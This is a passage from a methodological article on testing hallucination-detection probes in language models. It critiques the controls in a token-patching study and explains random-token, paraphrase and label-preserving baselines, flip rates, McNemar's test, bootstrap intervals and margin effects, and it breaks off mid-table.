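Luo and colleagues also found that models answered question-anchored cases correctly more often and less often replied that they could not answer. In PopQA, these cases also concerned more popular subjects. The researchers infer that the question-anchored signal dominates when a model has learned the relevant fact, and the answer-anchored signal when it has not. A classifier could predict a case's group from the unaltered hidden states with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.93, and two new detectors use this prediction. One trains a separate probe for each group and weights their outputs by the predicted group. The other strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question. On PopQA with Llama-3-8B, this attention method raised the AUC from 0.887 for an ordinary probe to 0.940, and its gains across the six base models and four datasets range from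 about 0.02 to 0.12. The separate probes gained less, reaching 0.921 in the same example, but they did better there than a pair of ordinary probes (0.891), which suggests that sorting cases by group is useful. The attention method's larger gains are harder to attribute to sorting, because it also trains extra parameters for every attention head, and the study includes no version with those parameters but without the sorting.

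### The sorting objection

Luo and colleagues sorted cases by whether their labels flipped under one intervention, then compared how often the labels flipped under another. If a case's score is close to the threshold, its label will flip easily under both. Such cases would end up in the question-anchored group whether or not they depend more on the question.

Suppose, for example, that one case has a score of −0.3 and another a score of −3, and that knockout and the subject swap each add 1 to every score. The first case flips under both interventions and the second under neither. The flip rate is then 100% in the question-anchored group and 0% in the answer-anchored group, although each intervention changed both scores by the same amount.

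The random-token rates partly address this objection. Random swaps flip fewer labels than subject swaps, so the question-anchored cases are not so fragile that any disturbance flips them. But suppose a random swap in the same example adds 0.2 to every score. It flips neither case, so the subject swap's flip rate is 100 percentage points higher than the random swap's in one group and equal to it in the other. A difference in margin alone can therefore produce this pattern too. The random-token rates show that the subject matters within each group, but not whether it matters more in one group than in the other.

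At first sight, the size of the knockout effect counts against the objection. A case can cross the threshold by changing only a few percentage points, but the average change in the charts appears to be tens of points, so many question-anchored cases must have started well away from 0.5.

The sigmoid compresses changes in the score when the probability is near 0 or 1. If the probe gives its original label a probability of 0.80 and knockout lowers that label's score by 2.77, the probability falls to 0.20, a drop of 60 percentage points. If the starting probability is 0.99, the same change in score lowers it only to 0.86. The label stays the same and the probability drops by just 13 points, so the case looks stable. Charting changes in the score itself would avoid this problem.

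Question-anchored cases also may not be close to the threshold. They tend to involve popular subjects and correct answers, and a probe might well be confident about those. This suggests a different explanation, based on which label a case starts with.

Suppose that blocking the subject pushes nearly every score towards "hallucinated", because the hidden states then resemble those for a subject the model knows little about. Only cases that start as "factual" could then flip, so the question-anchored group would consist mostly of answers that the probe first labelled factual. Since the probe is usually right, that group would also have more correct answers and probably more popular subjects, which is what Luo's team found. The group would also be predictable from the hidden states, because the probe computes its starting score from them.

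This would also explain the token-patching result. All the cases in that test have true answers. The cases that the probe labelled factual would mostly be question-anchored, and a new subject could flip their label to "hallucinated". The cases that it wrongly labelled hallucinated would be answer-anchored, and a shift in the same direction would leave their label unchanged. The two groups would flip at different rates because they started on different sides of the threshold. This explanation is conjecture, but the published results can't exclude it because they don't separate flips by starting label.

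Matching cases on both label and margin could test whether fragility or the starting label explains why question-anchored cases flip more often. A researcher would keep only true answers that the probe labelled factual, pair each question-anchored case with an answer-anchored case that has nearly the same starting score, and compare the two groups' flip rates. If the question-anchored cases still flipped more often, neither explanation could account for the difference. If there were too few answer-anchored cases to form pairs, that would suggest the groups mostly reflect the starting label.

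The researcher could also measure how far knockout and the subject swap each move a score, instead of counting flips, and test whether the two changes are correlated among cases with similar starting scores. This would take into account large changes that don't cross the threshold. If the probe used to measure the swap were trained on different examples from the probe used to sort the cases, one probe's errors wouldn't affect both results. The scores needed for most of this already exist, since every label in the study comes from a score.

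Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked attention from the subject to the last token and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. A false answer counted as "associated" with the subject if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. They later found that attention from the subject matters more for associated errors, but acknowledge that this is "expected" given how they sorted the errors. As an independent check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and found that associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

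Token patching plays the same role for Luo and colleagues. It is a useful check because it changes the text instead of the attention weights. It is less independent in one respect, because the knockout and token-patching results both depend on whether the same probe's score crosses the same threshold, whereas Cheang's team measured a shift in the model's own output on a continuous scale.

### Two mechanisms or a continuum

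A yes-or-no rule sorts cases into two groups even when they differ only by degree. Suppose every case starts with a 90% probability for its label, and knockout lowers that probability by 0 to 80 percentage points, with every amount equally common. Drops of more than 40 points flip the label. The question-anchored group, whose labels flip, would then have an average drop of 60 points, and the answer-anchored group would average 20. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% confidence intervals would extend less than one point on either side of these averages. The charts would show two well-separated curves even though the drops are spread evenly, with no gap between the groups.

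Luo and colleagues cite the confidence intervals around their curves as evidence that the separation is robust. The intervals show that the group averages differ, but the averages would also differ if the cases lay on a continuum. Distinguishing two kinds of case from a continuum would require the distribution of individual score changes before any sorting. Two clusters with few cases between them would support two kinds, while a single broad hump would suggest a continuum. The saliency scores are the closest the study comes to such a distribution, but their two peaks may partly reflect whether the probe was right.

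Even two clear clusters would not establish two mechanisms, because one mechanism could produce both if the inputs themselves fell into two kinds. The inputs could plausibly differ in how much the model has learned about the subject, as Cheang and colleagues suggest. In Llama-3-8B, unassociated errors made up 94% of responses for the least popular subjects and 34% for the most popular, while correct answers rose from 5% to 52%. When the model has learned little about a subject, blocking attention to it removes little information, so rare subjects would show a small knockout effect even without a separate route for judging their answers.

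Results from Cheang's team also cast doubt on what the question-anchored signal measures. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. This kind of error, called an associated error, depends on the subject just as much as a correct answer does. A probe on Llama's last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors, which lack this link to the subject, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure was only 0.69 for associated errors. Subject popularity alone reached 0.87 on the unassociated errors. The team concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly whether what it recalls is true.

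A probe can also depend on the question for reasons unrelated to truth or recall. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including the one by Seo and colleagues, found question-level and dataset-level shortcuts. A probe could use the question's topic as a shortcut. Blocking the subject and property hides much of the topic, so such a probe would also produce question-anchored cases.

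In cases labeled "answer-anchored", the probe may still use the question when it is present, because knockout can show only that the verdict does not need the question. Cheang and colleagues found that a probe on the subject's hidden state, which the model computes before it writes any answer, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91. Those errors mostly concern obscure subjects, as do the answer-anchored cases in PopQA. In such cases the question and the answer may each carry enough evidence for the verdict, so removing either one would leave the verdict unchanged.

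## What random-token and other controls rule out

A subject swap can flip a probe's label just because the probe's score started near the threshold, where almost any edit may push it across. If 40% of labels flip when other US states replace "South Carolina", we can't tell from that figure alone how many flips were caused by the false answer and how many by the disturbance itself.

A random-token control estimates how many labels flip just because a swap disturbs the text. The researcher replaces randomly chosen tokens in the same way, reruns the model, applies the same probe and counts the flips. If random swaps flip 35% of labels, disturbance could explain most of the 40% flipped by the subject swap, but if they flip 5%, it explains little. This comparison is valid only if the random swap disturbs the text about as much as the subject swap does.

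### What a control has to match

In the prompt "What is the capital of South Carolina, according to the school atlas? It is Columbia," replacing "of" with "for" is a little awkward but keeps the meaning. Few labels should flip, so nearly any subject swap will flip more. Replacing "school atlas" with "road map" is a harder test because it brings in new content, exchanging two nouns for two others, while the question stays grammatical and Columbia stays correct. If putting in "North Dakota" flips many more labels than putting in "road map", new content alone is a poor explanation for the difference. A comparison with "for" can't show this, because "for" adds no content.

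The number and position of the replaced tokens also matter. If "South Carolina" is two tokens, a control that replaces only one makes a smaller edit. An edit affects only the hidden states from its position onward, so an early edit can disturb more of the text than a late one.

Broken grammar can bias the comparison in the other direction. Replacing "of" with "director" produces "What is the capital director South Carolina", and a label might flip because the sentence is ungrammatical. A control made of such sentences would overstate how much a grammatical subject swap disturbs the model. Random-token swaps can therefore disturb the model too little or too much to be a good control, and an average over both kinds is hard to interpret.

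A sentence can also be grammatical but unusual. The standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text is perplexity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used it to estimate how far a statement departs from the model's training data. For a text of *N* tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

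where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Controls for token patching should match the altered questions in perplexity, calculated without the answer. A model that has learned the capital of North Dakota will assign a low probability to "Columbia" after a question about it, and that low probability is part of the cue the swap is meant to introduce. Controls matched on the perplexity of the whole text would tend to have improbable answers too, which could hide the effect under study.

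### The random tokens in the hallucination study

Luo and colleagues found lower flip rates after random-token swaps and conclude that the effects are not "mainly due to general semantic disruption from token replacement". Their paper doesn't specify how many random tokens they replaced, where those tokens were in the text, what replaced them, or whether the random draw could include the exact tokens. The code is public, so a reader may be able to find these details there.

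The original South Carolina question has eight tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one. Without the exact tokens "capital", "South" and "Carolina", only "What", "is", "the", "of" and the question mark remain. A random-token control that skips the exact tokens would therefore replace only function words and punctuation, which makes it too weak. If the control can include the exact tokens, two tokens chosen at random will include at least one of them 64% of the time. The control will then often change the subject or the property itself, which makes it too strict.

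A third possibility is that the random tokens were drawn from the answer as well as the question. Together, the question and answer have 35 tokens by the same count, and 24 of them come after "Columbia". The published random-token rates are for probes at "Columbia", so replacing any of those 24 could not flip the label. Drawing from the question alone seems more likely, because the random tokens in the attention-blocking experiment were drawn that way.

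The random-token result rules out the simplest rival explanation, that replacing any token flips as many labels as replacing the subject. It doesn't rule out that replacing any important noun or name would flip as many. Function words carry little meaning of their own, so a control that mostly replaces them can't measure semantic disruption well. Separate flip rates for random function words and random content words would help resolve this, though many short questions contain no content word outside the exact tokens.

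### Paraphrase baselines

The same problem arises when researchers change one detail of a prompt and look for a change in the model's answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that such experiments need to measure, as a baseline, how often the answer changes when the prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning.

Yang and colleagues base their argument on compound treatments, a term from causal inference for interventions that bundle the factor of interest with other things that may have their own effects. Any prompt edit is a compound treatment, because a researcher can't change a patient's gender in a text without choosing particular words. A model may respond differently to changing "he" to "she" throughout than to changing "gender: male" to "gender: female", even though both edits set the same variable. In that case, "the effect of gender" has no single value. The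 assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect is called treatment variation irrelevance, and Yang and colleagues think prompt experiments generally violate it.

In token patching, too, a flip rate measured with one wording may not hold for others. To make the question about North Dakota, a researcher could write "North Dakota", "the Peace Garden State" or "the state that contains Fargo". Each makes "Columbia" false, but they differ in length, familiarity and how much inference they require. One remedy is to try several wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead compare the targeted edit with harmless edits of similar size.

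To make the control paraphrases, the researchers calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes and have GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write a paraphrase that changes a similar share. In one patient's message, swapping the gender changes one token of 58, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. If it fails, the researchers normally keep the closest attempt that does not exceed that share.

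They first tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, but matched paraphrases changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.27), so the 14.9% is little evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, but gave stronger evidence of a gender effect (*p* = 0.04).

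Yang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the edit matters. They paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five levels, from 5% to 60% of tokens changed, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three yes-or-no questions about each. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage the problem at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. Each rise amounts to only eight flips. The rate stayed flat on the third question, but the model nearly always answered "yes" to it, so a trend could not have appeared there. A subject swap that changes a quarter of a question's tokens therefore needs a control that changes about as many.

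The descriptions came from MedPerturb, a dataset that an earlier team had used to argue that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated that analysis with matched paraphrases as a baseline. They tested four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Three questions, five measures of change and two models brought the total to 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

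Another, simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, "A family member came with me to the appointment." For the question about managing at home, the table gives the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate after the targeted edit minus the rate after the control.

| Edit and model | Excess over irrelevant sentence | Excess over matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language, 8B | 26 points | 17 points |
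| Colourful language, 70B | 10 points | 2 points |
| Uncertain language, 8B | 12 points | 0 points |
| Uncertain language, 70B | 8 points | 0 points |

The style edits often change more than half of a text's tokens, while the added sentence is short. Uncertain language seems to matter when compared with the added sentence, but it changes no more answers than paraphrases of more similar size. Even the paraphrases were often too small to match the largest edits. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, GPT-5.2's paraphrases came within half a point of the target size in only 43 of 196 cases, so the 17-point excess for colourful language may be somewhat too high. For edits of up to 5%, they did so in 153 of 157 cases, and most subject swaps in a long question and answer are closer to that size.

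One objection is that the baseline may be too strict. A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, especially in medicine, where a different word may make a symptom sound more serious. The answer may then change for a good reason, but the researcher counts it as a reaction to wording, which inflates the baseline and can hide a real effect. Yang and colleagues agree, and say a null result should therefore be read only as showing that the effect was indistinguishable from the baseline, not that it was absent. They also note that their medical samples were small.

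They swapped the patient's gender again, but this time asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answers flipped 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after paraphrasing. This is some evidence that the baseline doesn't hide large effects, but it doesn't show whether a moderate effect would be detected. The concern is smaller for factual questions, because a researcher can check whether the old answer is still correct after the rewording.

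A paraphrase can also change the meaning too little to be a fair control. Changing "somewhat" to "fairly" and changing "male" to "female" both affect one token, but the first change barely alters the meaning. For a subject swap, a paraphrase that keeps every name may understate the disturbance that a new name causes.

### From model outputs to probe labels

Yang and colleagues counted changes in models' answers, whereas token patching counts changes in a probe's label, so the percentages they found don't apply to token patching. On MedPerturb, each answer was the majority of three sampled responses, so chance affected the answers. A model's output also depends on all of its layers, while a probe measures one direction in one layer.

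The design of the comparison does carry over. Swapping "South Carolina" for "North Dakota" changes several things at once, just as swapping a patient's gender does, whether the researcher measures an answer or a probe score. The link between the size of an edit and the number of flips probably carries over too, but researchers would have to measure it for each probe.

Haller and colleagues compared outputs and probes on the same sentences, which few studies do. They took simple true and false statements and made them less familiar without changing their meaning, for instance by adding typos, translating them or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then tested how well several methods could separate true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the original sentences, every method reached an AUC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, performance fell for a linear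 probe (a slope of −0.43) and fell faster when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true (−0.64). Output flip rates may therefore overstate how easily wording disturbs a probe. But Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered set of sentences, whereas token patching keeps the probe fixed, so the probe may do worse there.

Tests of fixed probes give very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty" direction that separated two kinds of hidden state almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On reworded questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing, even when only individual words were replaced. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, a probe for correct answers reached 0.926 on unseen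 questions whose answers had new openings such as "To be precise". This change was much milder because the rest of the answer stayed the same. Neither experiment measured flip rates, but together they suggest that a paraphrase control could give a rate near zero for one probe and a high rate for another, so a researcher can't assume that another study's rate applies to their own probe.

### Comparing the controls

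Each control changes something different, so each excludes a different explanation for the flips.

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Words at random places | The subject, if the draw skips it | Replacing any words flips as many labels |
| Matched paraphrase | The wording, by a similar amount | The meaning and the correct answer | The probe reacts to wording |
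| Irrelevant added sentence | The length, and the position of later tokens | Every original word | The probe reacts to extra text or shifted positions |
| Label-preserving swap | The subject | The truth of the answer | The probe reacts to any new subject |
| Identical rerun | Nothing | The whole text | The computation is noisy |

Yang and colleagues added the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." before descriptions of patients in pain. This significantly changed the probability that GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, would refuse pain treatment in all eight demographic groups they tested. In token patching, adding a sentence like this is most useful as a control when the old and new subjects differ in length, because swapping them also shifts the later tokens.

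The label-preserving swap is the control most similar to the subject swap. In "In which country is Lyon? It is France.", replacing "Lyon" with "Turin" makes the answer false, while replacing it with "Lille" leaves it true. Both edits put a new city in the same position, so they differ mainly in whether France is the correct answer. If "Turin" flips many labels and "Lille" flips few, general disruption or the presence of a new name can't easily explain the difference. Random patch samples sometimes include label-preserving swaps, as with the two songs from *My Fair Lady*, and a researcher can separate these out and use them as a control.

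This design still can't distinguish a false answer from an unexpected one. If the model has learned where Turin is, it will assign "France" a low probability there, so the output of a probe that tracks only how expected a word is would flip too.

### Identical reruns

A rerun gives the model exactly the same text twice. This is useful when a model writes its own answers, because they can vary between runs. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether changing an emergency patient's gender changed five models' ratings of how urgently the patient needed care, on a scale from 1 to 5. As a control, they ran 500 patient descriptions through Gemini-3-Flash twice, with the model set to choose its most probable output. The ratings differed in 2 of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%). Swapping the patient's name and gender changed 11.7% of ratings, so noise explains little of that model's flip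 rate. However, the reruns and the main experiment used different cloud services, which may not be equally stable.

The low figure may not hold for the other models. In a "blind" condition, Young and Matthews removed each patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. They treat this as a way to reduce bias, but it should also make the two versions of each description identical, so the condition in effect runs the same prompt twice. Ratings differed in 0.5% of these pairs for Gemini-3-Flash, 11.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super. DeepSeek's rate with the names and genders included was 12.0%, so almost all of its differences could be noise. However, those differences disadvantaged women about twice as often as men when gender was visible, and were balanced in the blind condition.

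A rerun also can't show how a model reacts to edits that shouldn't matter. Young and Matthews replaced some names with others common among people of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". These swaps don't affect how urgently someone needs care, but 18.5% of Gemini's ratings changed. The switch between cloud services may account for some of these changes. Still, a researcher who compared the 11.7% only with the 0.4% would probably attribute changes to gender that any new name might cause.

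Yang and colleagues found a similar gap on MedPerturb when they sampled ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than matched paraphrases did. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

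A rerun is even less informative when a probe reads a fixed text, because the model generates nothing and so no sampling takes place. The model processes the same question and answer once and should produce the same hidden states each time, apart from small rounding differences between machines or batches. These could flip a label only if its score were almost exactly at the threshold. The expected rerun flip rate is therefore zero, and nearly every swap will exceed it whether or not the content matters. A rerun is still an easy way to find programming errors, but it becomes a proper control only if the researcher lets the model write a new answer after each swap.

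### Controls for one experiment

A good experiment would start with a property for which many subjects share an answer, such as the country a city is in. State capitals don't qualify, because no other U.S. state has Columbia as its capital. With "In which country is Lyon? It is France." as the context sample, the researcher would run these versions:

1. **Targeted swap:** replace "Lyon" with "Turin", which makes the answer false.
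2. **Label-preserving swap:** replace "Lyon" with "Lille", which leaves it true. The two new cities should have the same number of tokens, similar popularity and similar perplexity in the question.
3. **Matched paraphrase:** change as many tokens as the swap does without changing the meaning, for example "In what country is Lyon?"
4. **Positive control:** keep the question and change the answer to "Italy". A probe that detects false answers should flip here.
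5. **Rerun:** process a few texts twice to check the software.

The main comparison is between "Turin" and "Lille". If both flip the label equally often, the probe is probably reacting to a new city and not to a false answer. The paraphrase then helps show whether a new name affects the probe more than a small change in wording does. If the positive control rarely flips the label, the probe may be poor at detecting false answers of this kind, so a low flip rate for "Turin" wouldn't show that its output doesn't depend on the question.

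A control that adds a sentence is worth including if the researcher can't match the lengths of the subjects. A random-token swap would make the results easier to compare with those of Luo and colleagues. A researcher who uses one should report how many tokens changed, where they were and what replaced them, with separate rates for content words and function words. Using several replacement cities for each question is better than using one.

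Each context sample should go through every version, so that differences between questions don't distort the comparison. This limits the experiment to properties with shared answers, a narrower set than the trivia questions Luo and colleagues used. They could still apply the check to part of their data by finding pairs of questions about the same property that have the same answer.

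## Calculating and reading a flip rate

For each case, the same probe labels the original text, the subject swap and a control swap. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a swap changes the label. It depends partly on how strongly the hidden states respond to the swap and partly on how close the probe's scores were to the threshold beforehand, so the rate alone doesn't show how strong the response was.

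### Flip rate and excess flip rate

Let $y_i$ be the label of case *i* before any swap and $y_i^{\text{exact}}$ its label after the exact tokens change. For *N* cases, the flip rate is

$$F_{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i^{\text{exact}} \neq y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The same formula with the random-token swap gives $F_{\text{random}}$. The excess flip rate *E*, and the difference *D* between the excesses of two groups, are

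$$E = F_{\text{exact}} - F_{\text{random}}, \qquad D = E_1 - E_2$$

Here is an invented example with 200 cases in each group:

| | Flips after exact swap | Flips after random swap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 140 (70%) | 40 (20%) | 50 points |
| Group two | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 10 points |

The excesses differ by 40 percentage points. Comparing only the exact swaps would give a difference of 50 points, but 10 of those points also appear when random tokens change.

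Dividing the exact rate by the random rate, instead of subtracting, can reverse the ranking of the groups. Suppose the exact and random rates are 90% and 60% in one group and 30% and 10% in another. The first group has the larger excess (30 points against 20), but the second has the larger ratio (3 against 1.5). The first group's excess also cannot exceed 40 points, because random swaps already flip 60% of its labels. A paper should therefore report all four rates.

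### Testing the excess

The two swaps act on the same cases, so a researcher can count how often they flip the same label. In group one of the invented example, the counts are:

| | Flips after random swap | No flip after random swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after exact swap | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| No flip after exact swap | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The 30 cases that flip under both swaps add equally to both rates, and the 50 that never flip add to neither. The excess comes from the other 120 cases, of which 110 flip only under one swap and 10 only under the other, so it is (110 − 10) / 200, or 50 percentage points.

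McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those 120 cases. If the two swaps were equally likely to flip a label, each case that flips under just one of them would be like a fair coin toss. With *b* cases that flip only under the exact swap and *c* only under the random swap, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(110-10)^2}{120} \approx 83.3$$

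A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of this test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly. The paper uses it to test whether compressing a model has lowered its accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same here. The chance of 110 or more heads in 120 fair tosses is about 1 in 10²², so chance is not a credible explanation for the excess in group one.

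A *p*-value does not show how precisely the data measure the excess, which calls for an interval. One method is the bootstrap, which Yang and colleagues used in their paraphrase experiments:

1. Draw 200 cases at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep each case's three labels together, and calculate the excess in the new sample.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
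4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 1,000 results as a 95% interval.

For group one the interval would run from about 42 to 58 points. A formula from Kübler's team gives nearly the same answer. If $P_b$ and $P_c$ are the shares of cases that flip only under the exact and only under the random swap, the standard error of the excess is

$$\mathrm{SE}(E) = \sqrt{\frac{P_b + P_c - (P_b - P_c)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 + 0.05 - 0.50^2}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

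Keeping the pairs together makes little difference here, because treating the two swaps as separate experiments would give 0.043. Pairing helps more when the same cases tend to flip under both swaps. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison between a model and its compressed copy.

*D* needs its own confidence interval, because a significant excess in only one group would not establish that the groups differ. Suppose that in group two, 12 cases flip under both swaps, 28 under the exact swap only and 8 under the random swap only. The standard error of that group's excess is 2.9 points. The standard error of *D* is then √(4.2² + 2.9²), or 5.1 points, and its 95% interval is about 30 to 50. Luo and colleagues describe the question-anchored cases as significantly more sensitive to token patching,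 but they name no significance test for the flip rates.

### Repeated patch samples

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which they aren't if the researcher reuses a patch sample. Suppose "North Dakota" replaces the subject in 20 questions, and something about that name, such as its rarity in the probe's training data, pushes scores towards "hallucinated". All 20 labels then become more likely to flip for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than if the researcher had used 20 different names.

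When cases share patch samples, the standard formula multiplies the variance of the flip rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per patch sample and *r* is the correlation between results that share one. For 200 cases that share 10 patch samples, with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 cases then give about as much precision as 69 independent cases, and the interval for group one widens from 42–58 to 36–64 points.

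Random draws from a large dataset seldom repeat a patch sample, but matched draws do so more often because few subjects have the right type, length and popularity. Cases that share a patch sample are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole clusters, with all cases that share a patch sample entering or leaving together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent, and Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, resample test items from the same source together. If each context sample also appears several times with different patch samples, the bootstrap should resample both context samples and patch samples.

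*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work by Miller in which clustered standard errors could be more than three times the usual ones. Clustering doesn't help when an experiment has only one patch sample, however many context samples it has, because the data can't show what effect a different name would have had.

### Margins

A label flips only if the probe's score crosses the threshold. The score *s* was defined earlier so that positive values mean "hallucinated". It is easier here to use $t = -s$, so that positive values mean "factual" and evidence of a false answer lowers *t*. The margin is the distance of *t* from zero.

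A shift of −1 flips a case that starts at 0.3 but not one that starts at 3, although both move by the same amount.

Two groups can also have different flip rates even when every score shifts by the same amount. A shift of −1 flips 50% of the cases in a group whose starting scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, but only 10% in a group whose starting scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a general version of this relation. The study compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies and counted how often the most probable next token changed. For small disturbances,

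$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of cases per unit of score right beside the threshold, and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$ is the average size of the shift. The half appears because compression pushed scores towards the threshold about as often as away from it, and only the first kind of push can cause a flip.

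A subject swap that makes an answer false should push scores mostly in one direction. If it always does, the flip rate is the density times the shift, without the factor of one half. In the two groups above, the densities are 0.5 and 0.1, so a shift of 1 gives flip rates of 50% and 10%. Random-token swaps probably push scores in both directions. If so, an exact swap could flip twice as many labels as a random swap while moving the scores no further on average. The extra flips would still be evidence that the probe responds to the content, because a consistent direction needs an explanation, but they wouldn't show that the response is twice as large.

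A flip shows the minimum distance the score moved. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) proves, for image classifiers, that a label can flip only if the scores shift by enough to cover the starting margin. The same holds for a probe with one score, where a case that starts at 3 must move by at least 3 to flip. If a case doesn't flip, we know only that its score did not move that far in that direction.

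### Measuring the shift

The simplest fix is to report the average change in score alongside the flip rate. For each case, the researcher subtracts the score before the swap from the score after it, does the same for the control, and then averages the difference between the two changes across cases. In the example with margins up to 2 and up to 10, both groups would show the same mean shift of −1, even though their flip rates differ.

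Unlike a flip rate, a mean shift depends on the scale of the probe's scores. Doubling all of a probe's weights and its constant doubles every score and every shift, but changes no labels. Probes can differ widely in scale, depending on how well they separate their training data and how strongly the fitting method limits the size of the weights. Comparisons between layers or models should therefore use a standard unit, such as the shift divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores.

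Another remedy is to compare only cases with similar starting margins. The following invented figures show how much this can matter:

| Starting margin | Flip rate in both groups | Cases in group A | Cases in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 80% | 120 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Above 3 | 5% | 20 | 120 |
| Overall flip rate | | 57.5% | 20% |

At any given margin the groups have the same flip rate, so the 37.5-point gap comes entirely from group A having more cases near the threshold. Narrow margin bands work best, because cases in a wide band may still differ in margin.

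A plot avoids having to choose bands. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an irrelevant passage of text. For each question they plotted the margin with the passage against the margin without it, where a positive margin meant "yes". The points lay close to a straight line. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether an object is in a picture, the line was

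$$m_{\text{after}} \approx 0.55\,m_{\text{before}} - 1.05$$

and it accounted for 90% of the variance. The passage therefore pulled every answer towards "no" and also shrank the margins. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a starting margin of 1.9, so "yes" answers below about 1.9 tended to flip.

On this line, an answer that starts at 0.3 ends at about −0.9, and one that starts at 3 ends at 0.6. The second answer moves twice as far (2.4 against 1.2), but only the first flips, so a flip count would include only the answer that responded less. A mean shift would also hide the pattern, because it averages over a response that grows with the starting margin.

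Wang and colleagues also grouped questions by starting margin and found that the groups nearest the threshold had the highest flip rates across models and datasets. Cases near the threshold will probably account for most of the flips in token patching as well.

A useful plot for token patching would put the starting score on the horizontal axis and the shift on the vertical axis, with exact and random swaps in different colours. If the exact swaps lie below the random ones at every starting score, the subject has an effect that margins can't explain. If the two sets overlap, any excess flip rate is suspect. Luo and colleagues already report changes in the probe's probability for attention knockout and for removing the question, so they could do the same for token swaps without a new kind of measurement.

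### The direction of a flip

The basic formula counts a change from "factual" to "hallucinated" the same as the reverse. In a token-patching test, the two changes mean opposite things, because a probe that detects false answers should change its label only from "factual" to "hallucinated".

If the probe wrongly labels a true answer "hallucinated", the label can flip only to "factual", even though the swap has now made the answer false. The ordinary flip rate counts this flip as evidence that the probe responds as intended, but it is evidence against that.

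Suppose the probe in group one labelled 170 of the 200 true answers "factual" and 30 "hallucinated". The flips might divide as follows:

| Original label | Cases | Flips after exact swap | Flips after random swap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
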